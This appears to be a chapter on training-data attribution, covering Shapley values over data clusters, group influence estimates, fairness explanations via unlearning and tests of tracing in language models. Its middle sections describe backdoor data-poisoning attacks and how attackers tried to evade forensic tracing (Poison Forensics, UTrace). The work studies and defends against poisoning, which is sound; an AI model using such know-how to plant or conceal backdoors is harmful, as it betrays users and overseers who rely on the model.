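The last row comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way to divide a payout among players who earn it together. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the amount by which the payout rises on joining. That amount depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

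$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all players, $S$ is a group that doesn't include player $i$, and $v(S)$ is what that group earns on its own. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$.

In the duplicate case, the players are the two copies, and the payout is 1 if the model predicts repayment and 0 if it predicts default. The other loans stay in the data. In half of the orders, the first copy joins before the second and raises the payout from 0 to 1. In the other half, it joins after the second and adds nothing. Its value is $\frac{1}{2} \times 1 + \frac{1}{2} \times 0 = \frac{1}{2}$, and the second copy has the same value.

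Shapley proved that only this rule has all four of these properties: the values add up to the whole payout, interchangeable players get equal values, a player who never changes the payout gets 0, and a player's value in two games combined is the sum of that player's values in each.

Shapley values add up, but they don't show what a removal would do. Each loan gets 1/2 in both columns of the table, although deleting one loan changes nothing in the first case and flips the prediction in the second. An auditor dividing responsibility among data suppliers may want the Shapley value, but someone deciding whether to delete a record needs the effect of deleting it.

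### Clusters as players

Brandsæter and Glad treat clusters of training data as the players in a game. They divide the data into $K$ clusters that don't overlap and train a model $f_S$ on each combination $S$ of clusters. The payout is that model's prediction for the case $x$ being explained, $v(S) = f_S(x)$. A cluster's value is the average change in the prediction when its data is added to the training set. Because the model is retrained for each combination, the value includes effects that would be missed if the model were held fixed, such as a decision tree choosing different tests.

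The full calculation needs a model for each of the $2^K$ combinations of $K$ clusters, counting the empty one. That is 32 models for 5 clusters, 1,024 for 10 and more than a million for 20. Brandsæter and Glad therefore sample random orders, typically 250 for each cluster, and average the changes. They can also reuse the trained models to explain other predictions.

Someone has to choose what a model with no training data predicts. We can treat the 10 loans in the applicant's leaf as two clusters, keeping the tree's shape fixed to simplify the arithmetic. The branch office's four loans alone give a prediction of 100%, the other six alone give 50%, and all ten give 70%.

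| Prediction with no data | Value of the branch's loans | Value of the other loans | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +60 | +10 | 70 |
| 50% | +35 | −15 | 20 |

The other loans raise the prediction in the first row and lower it in the second. Brandsæter and Glad usually start from 0, but they suggest using the average outcome when it is known. The starting value matters for the same reason as the baseline in integrated gradients. Neither value for the branch equals the 20-point drop caused by removing its loans.

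The first test used simulated data in five clusters, one of which was an exact copy of another. Leaving out one of these two identical clusters hardly changed the average error of a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote or average their predictions). The two clusters still had equal Shapley values, apart from sampling noise.

In the next example, models trained on bicycle rentals from 2011 predicted daily rentals in 2012. The training data was divided into seven clusters, from the coldest days to the warmest. For two cool days, the two warmest clusters raised a linear model's prediction, because rentals level off on the hottest days, which flattens the fitted line and lifts its cold end. Someone who looked for the cause of this prediction only among similar days would have missed the warm clusters. In a model that averaged rentals on the three most similar days, warm clusters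 contributed to high predictions and cold clusters to low ones.

A cluster's effect can also be measured on the squared error instead of the prediction. Brandsæter and Glad falsified the rental counts for two days and used a model that copies the count from the most similar day. The cluster containing the false counts increased the error on those two days but reduced it on 14 unaffected days.

Another simulation modelled the size of bank loans to people born in three countries. Country of birth was not an input to the model, so scores for the inputs alone would not have shown its effect. When the loan sizes in the training data depended on the country but the inputs did not, records from country A lowered everybody's prediction equally. When the inputs also depended on the country, those records lowered predictions for applicants from country A much more than for the others. Brandsæter and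 Glad say this could perhaps count as discrimination.

The most practical example used Shapley values to decide what data to collect. The task was to predict the largest bending loads on a ship's hull, using 10,000 training cases drawn from 33 kinds of sea. Taking more cases from the seas with high Shapley values, instead of equal numbers from each, reduced the squared error by 26% for a random forest and by 33% for a nearest-neighbour model. The method worked less well for some seas, including one where training only on cases from that sea was better.

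All of these models were small and quick to retrain. For a large neural network, even 32 training runs may be too many.

### Adding up influence functions

For a group, an influence function simply adds up the estimates for the members. The mean of 2, 4, 4 and 10 shows what goes wrong. If we remove a group $G$ of $m$ numbers from $n$ numbers with mean $\theta$, then

$$\text{estimated shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{z \in G}(\theta - z), \qquad \text{true shift} = \frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{z \in G}(\theta - z).$$

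For the two 4s, the estimate is 0.5, but the mean actually rises by 1, from 5 to 6. The estimate is too small by a factor of $n/(n-m)$, so the error grows with the share of the data that we remove. That factor is the same for all groups of the same size, so the estimates still rank those groups correctly.

*On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in real data. Estimated and actual group effects correlated well across many kinds of groups, even where the errors were large. The paper also shows mathematically that this correlation need not hold in general. A ranking of clusters by estimated influence is therefore more believable than the estimated size of any one effect.

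In *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) score groups of training examples directly, instead of scoring each example first. They report that this made influence functions, TracIn and TRAK up to 10 to 50 times faster, with some loss of accuracy. The method doesn't determine which examples belong together.

The correlation is also little help in finding an unknown group. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, used influence functions to look for training images that an attacker had planted in CIFAR-10. Both precision (the share of flagged images that were planted) and recall (the share of planted images that were flagged) stayed below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Shan and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the attack's need for a critical mass of planted images, each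 of which makes a small contribution that is hard to measure.

### Poison Forensics

This kind of attack is called data poisoning. In a typical backdoor attack, the attacker adds a yellow square to some training images and labels them all "speed limit". The trained model works normally on other images but labels a stop sign with a yellow square "speed limit". These attacks are good test cases for tracing because the researchers know exactly which cluster of data caused the mistake.

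The search by Shan and colleagues starts from one misclassified input and the full training set, and clears innocent data step by step:

1. For every training example, calculate a gradient for the last layer of the network. It shows how the parameters would move if the model had to forget the example, which here means giving every class the same probability.
2. Use k-means to divide the examples into two clusters by these gradients. Examples with similar effects on the parameters end up together, whatever they look like.
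3. Make the model "unlearn" one cluster. The software trains the finished model a little further, towards equal probabilities on that cluster and the original labels on everything else.
4. Check the misclassified input again. If the model is at least as confident in its mistake as before, the cluster is innocent and drops out of the search.
5. Divide the remaining examples in two and repeat, until nothing more can go.

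The test in the fourth step works because innocent data competes with the poison. For one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, the average loss on the attacker's chosen label was 0.09, or a probability of about 91%. Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, or 98%, while unlearning a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91, or 0.1%. The gap is so wide that the method only has to decide whether each cluster is poisoned, without estimating the size of its effect.

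Shan and colleagues ran 1,000 tracebacks for each of nine combinations of attack and dataset. In "dirty-label" attacks, the attacker chooses the labels as well as the data. The labels stay correct in "clean-label" attacks, and the attacker makes only small changes to the data, so the poison is harder to tell apart from clean data.

| Attack | Labels | Data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
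| BadNet | Dirty | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| BadNet | Dirty | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Trojan | Dirty | Faces (VGGFace) | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Eyeglasses as trigger | Dirty | Faces (Wenger) | 99.5% | 97.1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Clean | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Clean | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Witches' Brew | Clean | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| Witches' Brew | Clean | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% |
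| Malware backdoor | Clean | Program files | 99.2% | 98.2% |

Spectral signatures, an older defence that looks for unusual activations, did almost as well on the BadNet attacks but had a precision of only 2.1% on the malware backdoor.

Recall was lowest where some of the poison hadn't worked. In the eyeglasses attack, the method missed about 3% of the planted photographs. Repeating the attack without those photographs lowered its success rate by 0.08%, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen planted photographs lowered it by 1.02%. The missed photographs had therefore contributed very little, and the method was arguably right not to flag them.

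Attackers who had full knowledge of the method then tried to evade it. One countermeasure made the poison's gradients more like those of innocent data. Another added harmless "helper" examples to fill the gap between the two. Both weakened the attack much faster than they weakened the tracing. For example, with 10,000 helper examples, the Trojan attack succeeded only 21% of the time, while the tracing's precision was still 94.1%. Even when half of the training data was poison, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92%.

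These figures hold under fairly generous conditions, in which the investigator has the model, all of its training data and the exact input that went wrong, and the attacker controls at most half of the data. Shan and colleagues also warn of a "false flag", a misclassified input designed to make an innocent supplier look guilty, and want a person to confirm any accusation.

I think a planted attack is an unusually easy kind of cluster to find, because its examples all push the model towards one specific mistake that nothing else in the data supports. By contrast, a model's tendency to favour applicants from one branch office might come from a thousand loans that each have other effects as well, and there would be no list of the loans responsible to check the answer against.

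### UTrace and the data owners

An investigator may care more about who supplied poisoned images than about which images were poisoned. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) studies a setting in which several owners, such as hospitals, train a model together, using cryptography to keep their data secret from each other. Each owner's data forms a ready-made cluster.

Unlearning one owner's data at a time to see whether the mistake disappears can fail to identify who caused it, for the same reason as in the duplicate example. If two owners supply the same poisoned data, removing either owner's copy leaves the other in place, so neither owner appears responsible. Rose and colleagues prove that in an idealised setting even exact retraining fails in this way, so better unlearning would not solve the problem.

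UTrace compares the gradient of each training example with the gradient of the misclassified input at several checkpoints, as TracIn does, but uses cosine similarity, which ignores the gradients' length. At a given checkpoint, an example's score doesn't depend on how many copies of it exist. A data owner's score is the average of only its $k$ highest-scoring examples, because a few poisoned images among thousands of innocent ones would barely change an average over all of them. On CIFAR-10, 32 examples worked well. With fewer than 16, the score could miss the poison, and with too many, innocent examples diluted the score.

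Rose and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 among 10 owners and made between one and four of them malicious. They set the threshold for an accusation so that only about 0.1% of innocent owners would exceed it. These are the shares of malicious owners that each method caught:

| Attack | Unlearning, 1 malicious owner | UTrace, 1 malicious owner | Unlearning, 4 malicious owners | UTrace, 4 malicious owners |
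|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 95.5% |
| Mislabelled subpopulation | 92.1% | 72.2% | 1.6% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew | 25.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 79.4% | 35.3% | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| BadNets with noisy labels | 22.1% | 99.5% | 0% | 95.3% |

Unlearning did better in several cases with one malicious owner, and UTrace generally did better with four. An attacker can exploit the unlearning test with the noisy attack, which mixes random wrong labels into the poison so that the model is almost undecided about the attacker's inputs. Unlearning pushes the model towards being undecided anyway, so it has little effect on the model's outputs for those inputs, and the guilty owner looks innocent. The comparison method unlearned whole owners' datasets and left out the clustering used in Poison Forensics, so the table doesn't show how well Poison Forensics would have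 done.

Both methods performed poorly on the clean-label attacks, Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent. When four owners carried out Witches' Brew, none of them passed UTrace's strict threshold for an accusation, although the top-ranked owner was always one of the four. An investigator could still use the ranking to decide whom to examine first.

Like TracIn, UTrace avoids the problem of duplicates by not estimating the effect of removing data, so an owner's high score doesn't show whether the model would have been right without that owner's data.

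### Describing the responsible data in words

A list of 500 suspicious records explains little, so pattern-based methods look for a responsible subset of the training data that fits a short description, such as "renters under 30". *Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2025) introduces one such method, FUME, for random forests that treat two groups of people differently.

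FUME first measures a disparity, such as the difference between older and younger applicants' chances of a favourable prediction. It then searches for patterns whose removal from the training data would shrink that disparity. If $F$ is the disparity with all the data and $F_T$ is the disparity without subset $T$, the proportional reduction is $(|F| - |F_T|)/|F|$.

The number of possible patterns is enormous, so the search starts with single conditions and combines them step by step. It drops patterns that are contradictory, cover too few people, or have too many conditions to be readable. It also stops extending a pattern that reduces the disparity less than the simpler patterns it came from. On a German credit dataset of 1,000 people, this left 2,299 patterns to evaluate.

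Surve and Pradhan evaluate them without retraining each time by using a forest designed for deletions. Each leaf stores a list of its training cases, and each fork stores statistics on some of the tests it could have used. When a deletion makes another test better, the software rebuilds only that part of the tree. In the loan example, the software would have detected that the job test was now better than the debt test.

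They checked the estimates against full retraining for 1,000 random subsets and 1,000 subsets that fit a pattern. Most of the estimates were close, though they could differ by up to 25% for subsets that held 5% to 15% of the data. Here is the top pattern of that size for each of five datasets:

| Dataset | Disparity by | Pattern | Share of training data | Reduction in disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
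| German credit | Age | Overdrawn account, many dependants | 5.0% | 97.8% |
| Adult income | Sex | Men with a bachelor's degree | 11.7% | 51.9% |
| New York police stops | Race | Women | 6.5% | 100% |
| Californian incomes | Sex | Overtime work in the private sector | 14.7% | 27.3% |
| Medical spending | Race | Cancer diagnosis, no chronic bronchitis | 5.9% | 80.8% |

The last column gives the effect of removing each pattern on its own, so its figures can't be read as shares of the disparity. The top five patterns for German credit reduce the disparity by 98%, 96%, 93%, 91% and 90%, which adds up to 468%. Removing any one of them nearly eliminates the disparity, which leaves little for removing the other four to reduce. In the medical data, four of the top five patterns are variations on a cancer diagnosis and mostly describe the same people.

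The search also keeps the patterns that score best on the test data. With 2,299 attempts on a small dataset, some of these patterns may have scored well partly by luck. Scoring them on new test data would show whether they did.

A pattern also doesn't explain why its members have the effect. Removing all women from the police data eliminated the racial disparity in predictions of who would be frisked, which Surve and Pradhan attribute to a strong correlation between sex and race in that subset. Training the model only on men would not be a reasonable fix. They present the patterns as places to look for errors in the data, which seems the right use for them.

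### The choice of clusters

Each of these methods can only find the clusters it can form. Poison Forensics forms them from gradients, so it can find examples that have nothing visible in common, but someone then has to work out what each cluster is. FUME's patterns are easy to read, but they can only use columns that exist in the table, so no pattern can include the branch office if nobody recorded it. UTrace would miss a cause spread thinly over all the owners.

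The effect also depends on the size of the cluster. In the Californian data, no pattern covering 5% to 15% of the people reduced the disparity by more than 27%. When Surve and Pradhan allowed patterns that covered over 30%, the reduction rose to about 70%. The patterns also changed with the definition of fairness. In the German data, the subsets responsible for unequal rates of favourable predictions differed from those responsible under other measures.

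A cluster can also hide opposite effects. Of the six loans from other branches in the applicant's leaf, three were repaid and three defaulted. If the model starts from 50% and gets only these six, its prediction stays at 50%, and the cluster seems to have no effect. Separating the repaid loans from the defaults would reveal two strong effects. Brandsæter and Glad suggest forming clusters from several variables at once, which might separate such cases, but they note that this makes the results harder to interpret.

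Shapley values depend on how the data is divided into clusters, even when the division reflects no relevant difference between the examples. Starting from 50%, the branch office's four loans, all repaid, had a value of 35 points as one cluster. Suppose that the bank records them as two clusters of two loans because two different employees handled them. The data is otherwise unchanged, but each pair now has a value of 21.25 points, so the branch's total rises to 42.5, and the value of the other six loans falls from −15 to −22.5. This happens because the six loans used to be added first in half of the orders and are now added first in only a third, so the branch's loans more often raise the prediction before the defaults are added. Anyone who plans to divide credit or blame this way should therefore choose the clusters before seeing the values.

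## How well does tracing to training data work on language models?

Researchers mostly score a large language model's training passages one at a time and then look at what the top-scoring passages have in common. They do this because nobody can neatly divide the training text into a few clusters in advance, let alone train a new model on every combination of them. In 2026, several groups tested whether the top-scoring passages are the ones a model learned from.

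### The first large models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. The largest of their four models had 52 billion parameters. The team approximated the Hessian with a method called EK-FAC and checked the estimates against the target that Bae and colleagues had proposed, rather than against retraining.

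They analysed models that had only been through pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. They therefore cautioned that a high score suggests a passage helped to make a response possible, but doesn't explain why the finished assistant gave that response and not another. The assistant whose responses they studied was larger than any of the four models, and the patterns of influence changed with model size, so they weren't sure how far their conclusions applied to it.

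Ruis and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that documents supporting the fact in question were among the 500 highest-scoring in only 30% to 55% of cases. It also cites the Ruis study and another as evidence that high-scoring text resembles the output more abstractly in larger models.

### Searching a whole training corpus

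Early studies searched a small sample of the training text for the sources of fewer than 100 outputs. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched the full training text. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million English web passages, and traced 5,415 facts, such as the country that Carleton College is in.

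The TrackStar method compares a passage's gradient with the output's gradient after several corrections. It divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size, so that a few parameters with huge gradients don't dominate. It uses a Hessian approximation that reduces the influence of whatever the questions have in common, such as their wording. It also scales all gradients to the same length, because long passages otherwise tend to score highly whatever they are about.

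Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with two search methods that don't use the model under study. BM25, a classic keyword search, ranks passages by which of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight. Gecko uses a separate model to turn each text into a list of numbers and ranks passages by how similar their numbers are to the query's.

One measure of success was the share of facts for which at least one of the top ten passages stated the fact, as judged by another language model. The other, the "tail-patch" score, was the rise in the probability of the right answer after the finished model was trained for one more step on a top passage.

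| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top 10 | Rise in probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |
| TrackStar without the Hessian | 39.3% | 1.95 points |
| TrackStar without the Hessian or length scaling | 1.5% | 0.04 points |

Keyword search was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but worse at finding passages that change the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state a fact raised the model's probability for that fact by 0.52 percentage points, while training on the sentences TrackStar retrieved raised it by 0.90.

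The tail-patch score favours methods like TrackStar. A training step moves the parameters along the passage's gradient, so comparing gradients is a direct way to predict its effect. The score also measures how much a finished model can still learn from a passage. If the model learned a fact early in training, the passage it learned from may have little effect now. Chang and colleagues suspect this is why TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts.

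OLMoTrace, a tool from 2025, looks for verbatim matches between a model's output and its training text. Its developers don't claim that the matching text caused the output.

### What the top passages contain

For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. Another 40% contained at least part of one of the names. In one example, the model correctly gave "Addis Ababa" to complete a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye had died. The top passage was a profile of a different Alemayehu, a professor in California, so the model may have guessed the city from the name. For a question about another man's native language, the top passage mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" a reasonable guess.

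Some results were noise. The top passage for Cadillac's origin in Detroit was a page about a comics podcast. Another high-scoring passage repeated many times that an entry was "only available in English", and such repetition can add up to a high score.

Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that supported the answer, often because the answer wasn't really wrong. For instance, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the answer key had "comedian". Most of the other passages matched only part of a name, which suggests the model was guessing from partial information.

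These explanations are sensible, but people can easily come up with a connection between a passage and an answer after seeing both. A stronger test would start with training data known to have affected the model's output.

### Removing the evidence before training

Sindlinger and colleagues set up such a test in three steps:

1. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and removed every sentence that had it from the training text.
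2. They trained one model on the full text and another on what was left. They then kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong.
3. They scored the training sentences for those questions and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed cluster.

The models were small. They used the design of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Removing the cluster often had a large effect. On sentences such as "I'm not playing anymore", where "anymore" needs the "not", the largest model's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

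The researchers tested plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC (a simpler relative of EK-FAC). They ranked training sentences by the difference between two scores, one for a correct test sentence and one for an incorrect version of it, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the effect of what the two test sentences have in common.

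| Property | Example | Top 10 from the removed cluster, best gradient method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity word | There are few cars | Up to 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Words that need a negative | I'm not playing anymore | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | Up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, public-domain and openly licensed text | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | Up to 35% | Lower |
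| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | Up to 26% | Lower |

Even 26% is far better than chance, because a fact might have only a few dozen supporting sentences among 5 million others. But most of the top ten sentences for a fact would still not state it. Real outputs also don't come with an incorrect version whose scores can be subtracted. For reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative, the scores for the correct sentence alone were not enough to find the right data.

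No method was best at everything. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

Tracing facts was difficult even before anyone calculated a score, because removing the text that supported a fact often didn't make the model forget it. The Wikipedia model knew roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training text supported reasonably well. After the researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, and the remaining mentions of the rarer names, the retrained model got only 261 of those facts wrong. The filter may have missed some mentions, and a model can sometimes guess the answer from related facts. Removing data also corrected some mistakes. For example, a model that named Warsaw as the capital of the Czech Republic could switch to Prague once the sentences about Warsaw were gone.

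For the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned just one of the two names, and only 19% mentioned both. A partly overlapping 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to length scaling, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text. The correction that stopped TrackStar from retrieving long, irrelevant passages evidently creates a bias towards short ones.

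The sentences from outside the cluster may still have influenced the models. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". In an earlier experiment that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text, and the models still learned to accept such phrases from related constructions. Part of the remaining 70% for reflexives may therefore be real influence. To find out how much, someone would have to retrain the models without those sentences too.

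The results also come from one training run per model. Two runs can differ by chance on some questions, so a few of the questions that seemed to depend on the removed data may not have depended on it.

### Invented facts, with one change at a time

A model can learn a real fact from many sources, so in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented facts that a model could learn only from their documents. They further trained Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on these documents. One set described made-up functions that always return the same value, and another described arbitrary rules, such as which queue a stalled vehicle should join.

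They then changed one property of the training data at a time. They varied the number of documents about each fact from 1 to 50, changed the number of facts, and added distractors (documents phrased just like the test question but about an irrelevant function). For facts with 50 documents, they measured what share of those documents appeared in the top 50.

Repetition badly hurt some methods, while the number of facts mattered less. For the invented functions, the share that TRAK found fell from about 90% with one document per fact to below 10% with 50. EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%, and no other gradient-based method exceeded 35%. Distractors reduced TRAK's share to almost nothing. On the queue rules, no gradient-based method exceeded 32%. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name that a keyword search could find.

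To find out why, Yu and colleagues scored each token separately. They found that the evidence lay in a few tokens, and that averaging over the whole document drowned it out. The usual loss made this worse. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient is related to that of another loss, the negative log-odds, by

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\;\nabla\!\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

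The factor $1-p$ is 0.8 for a token that the model predicts with 20% confidence and 0.01 for one that it predicts with 99% confidence. The better the model has learned the token that states the fact, the less that token counts. This may help explain the damage from repetition, since a model trained on 50 documents that state a fact is likely to predict it with high confidence.

The formula suggests an easy fix, which is to use the gradient of the log-odds. A second fix is to average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In the hardest version of the function test, with 50 documents per fact and distractors, these were the results for a plain comparison of gradients:

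| Loss | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 1% | 30% |
| Log-odds | 35% | 100% |

Averaged over all settings, the two fixes together improved the six methods that had used the usual loss by 35 to 72 percentage points. With one of the queue rules, the usual loss gave the highest scores to the names of irrelevant items and ranked a correct document 1,499th out of 1,500. The log-odds gave the highest scores to the words for the outcome and ranked the same document 12th.

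Yu and colleagues also removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model, and measured how much its accuracy dropped on an existing set of real facts. When they removed the most documents, switching to the log-odds increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Using both fixes increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the plain comparison of gradients. Each figure is an average over eight retrained models. Most of the gain came from the choice of loss, since keeping only the top ten tokens changed the drop by at most six points in either direction.

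This is good evidence that better scores find data the model depends on, and that some of the earlier failures had a fairly simple cause. But the facts came from a short phase of extra training, and the invented answers were single tokens. A long answer that draws on knowledge from across the pretraining text would be much harder to trace. The number of tokens to keep is also hard to choose when nobody knows the right documents in advance, and the best number was higher for the queue rules than for the functions.

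### Training on the output instead

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual question and ask how training on the output would affect the model's predictions of its training text. The influence function gives some support for this swap, because its formula has the same value when the output and the training passage are exchanged. The swap also avoids calculating a gradient for every training passage each time an output is traced.

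Their method, DABGO, makes two copies of the finished model. It trains one for ten steps to make the output more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely, while restraining changes to parameters that matter for the rest of the training data. If $\theta_-$ and $\theta_+$ are the parameters of the two copies and $\ell$ is the loss, the score for a training passage $x$ is

$$|\ell(x, \theta_-) - \ell(x, \theta_+)|.$$

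A passage closely connected to the output should become easier for one copy to predict and harder for the other. Using both copies worked better than using either alone.

The researchers trained two small GPT-2-style models, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on old books from Project Gutenberg. They let the models write freely and traced whole sentences or longer texts. To compare methods, they took one training step on the top passages and measured how much the output's probability changed, as a percentage of its original value:

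| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Books, top 1 | Books, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| Gecko | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

DABGO usually did best, though BM25 found a better single passage on Wikipedia, and Gecko did better for some small groups of passages from the books. This makes sense if a fact tends to come from one passage that shares its words, while a style comes from many. For a generated sentence about ancient Rome being "centered on the city of Rome", DABGO's top passage contained that phrase, while TrackStar's was about rulers in the British Isles.

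The measure counts changes in either direction, so a passage that makes the output less likely can score as well as one that makes it more likely. DABGO's score ignores direction too, which may give it an advantage. The books model was also very sensitive, since even a random passage changed the probability by 43%.

The retraining test is more convincing. For four texts generated by the books model, Berdoz and colleagues removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages each method ranked highest and trained a new model from scratch. Removing DABGO's choices consistently made the original text harder for the new model to predict than removing those of BM25, Gecko or TrackStar did. Four texts are very few, though, and even the larger Wikipedia model was trained on only 230 million tokens. DABGO also scores passages separately, so it can miss their joint effects.

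### Do the methods agree with each other?

Methods that measure the same influence should rank training data similarly. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. The methods were of four kinds: those based on gradients, a model's internal activations, separate text-comparison models like Gecko, and shared words. They further trained seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on each of five datasets, and scored 1,000 random documents from each dataset with every method.

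Different kinds of methods agreed very little. Rankings from gradients and from text-comparison models were almost uncorrelated, and this hardly depended on which language model the researchers used. More surprisingly, rankings from influence functions and plain gradients also had a negligible correlation on average, although the two methods differ only in the Hessian.

Schoenegger and Roth then ran a less demanding test, checking whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Methods of the same kind predicted each other's pairwise rankings well, and influence functions and plain gradients did so fairly well. The researchers conclude that methods can agree on which of two documents is more important without agreeing on the full ranking, which might explain why very different methods have done about equally well in practical tests.

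A less reassuring explanation is that the two gradient methods may agree in some test cases and give nearly opposite rankings in others. The prediction uses a single weight, fitted separately for each test case, and a negative weight reverses the first method's order. If the prediction is right for 75% of pairs, the two methods could therefore agree on 75% of them or disagree on 75% of them. A high success rate together with an average correlation near zero suggests a mix of the two. Such reversals would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which documents helped.

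The researchers also looked at which documents each method rated as similar. BM25, a keyword search method, often matched repeated phrases in the instructions, such as "persona" templates, that had little to do with the task. Other methods grouped refusals to answer unsafe requests with statements about the model's knowledge cut-off date. The topics are unrelated, but both kinds of response are about the model's limits and don't solve a task. Keyword search would probably miss much of the relevant data for a behaviour like this.

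Low agreement between methods means that an investigator's choice of method could determine which training data they identify as the cause of an output. It doesn't show which method is right, or even that any is wrong, since the methods may measure different things.

### Why the tests disagree

BM25 beats gradient-based methods in some tests and loses to them in others. It is hard to say why because, as Yu and colleagues point out, existing tests differ in their training text, questions and tasks all at once. The controlled experiments suggest some reasons.

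The simplest explanation is that the tests measure different things. Chang and colleagues found that a passage can state a fact without affecting the model much, or affect the model without stating the fact. They also found that the two measures agreed more in larger models and later in training, so tests on small models may exaggerate the difference.

Distinctive words also affect the results. BM25's perfect score on reflexive pronouns in Sindlinger and colleagues' tests is less impressive than it looks. Subtracting "The boy hurt herself" from "The boy hurt himself" cancels the shared words and leaves "himself", and a keyword search will almost certainly find sentences that contain that word. The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. Comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" leaves only the names of the countries, so BM25 treats any sentence about France as relevant. It did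 much better when it could use the whole correct sentence.

A tracing method that works on a few hundred candidate sentences may be useless on a real training corpus. Chang and colleagues scored methods by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. In one common test, where each fact has 300 wrong candidates, TRAK scored 0.401. Its score fell to 0.001 when they searched all 19.6 million sentences.

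TrackStar's results are harder to reconcile. It had the best tail-patch scores in Chang and colleagues' tests but was barely better than random on Wikipedia in Berdoz and colleagues'. The gap probably isn't due to Berdoz and colleagues leaving out the part of the Hessian that depends on the questions, because leaving out the whole Hessian had lowered TrackStar's score only slightly in the original tail-patch test. The small size of their models probably doesn't explain it either, because Sindlinger and colleagues found TrackStar the best gradient-based method for facts in models of a similar design. The remaining possible explanations are the switch from short answers to whole sentences, the decision to ignore the direction of a change, and differences in how the two groups implemented the method. Changing these one at a time, as Yu and colleagues did with their documents, could show which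 of them matter.

### Looking for toxic training data inside a model

All these methods need the training text, which an outside auditor may not have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) tested whether a model's internal features can reveal what kind of data it was trained on. The researchers trained one transformer on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test comment, they picked one of the two models at random, had it continue the text, and asked a judge whether it was the model trained on toxic comments.

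The judge received the comment and the continuation, with or without descriptions of the model's most important learned features. The researchers found these features with a sparse autoencoder and used Qwen3-14B, a language model, both to write the descriptions and to replace human judges.

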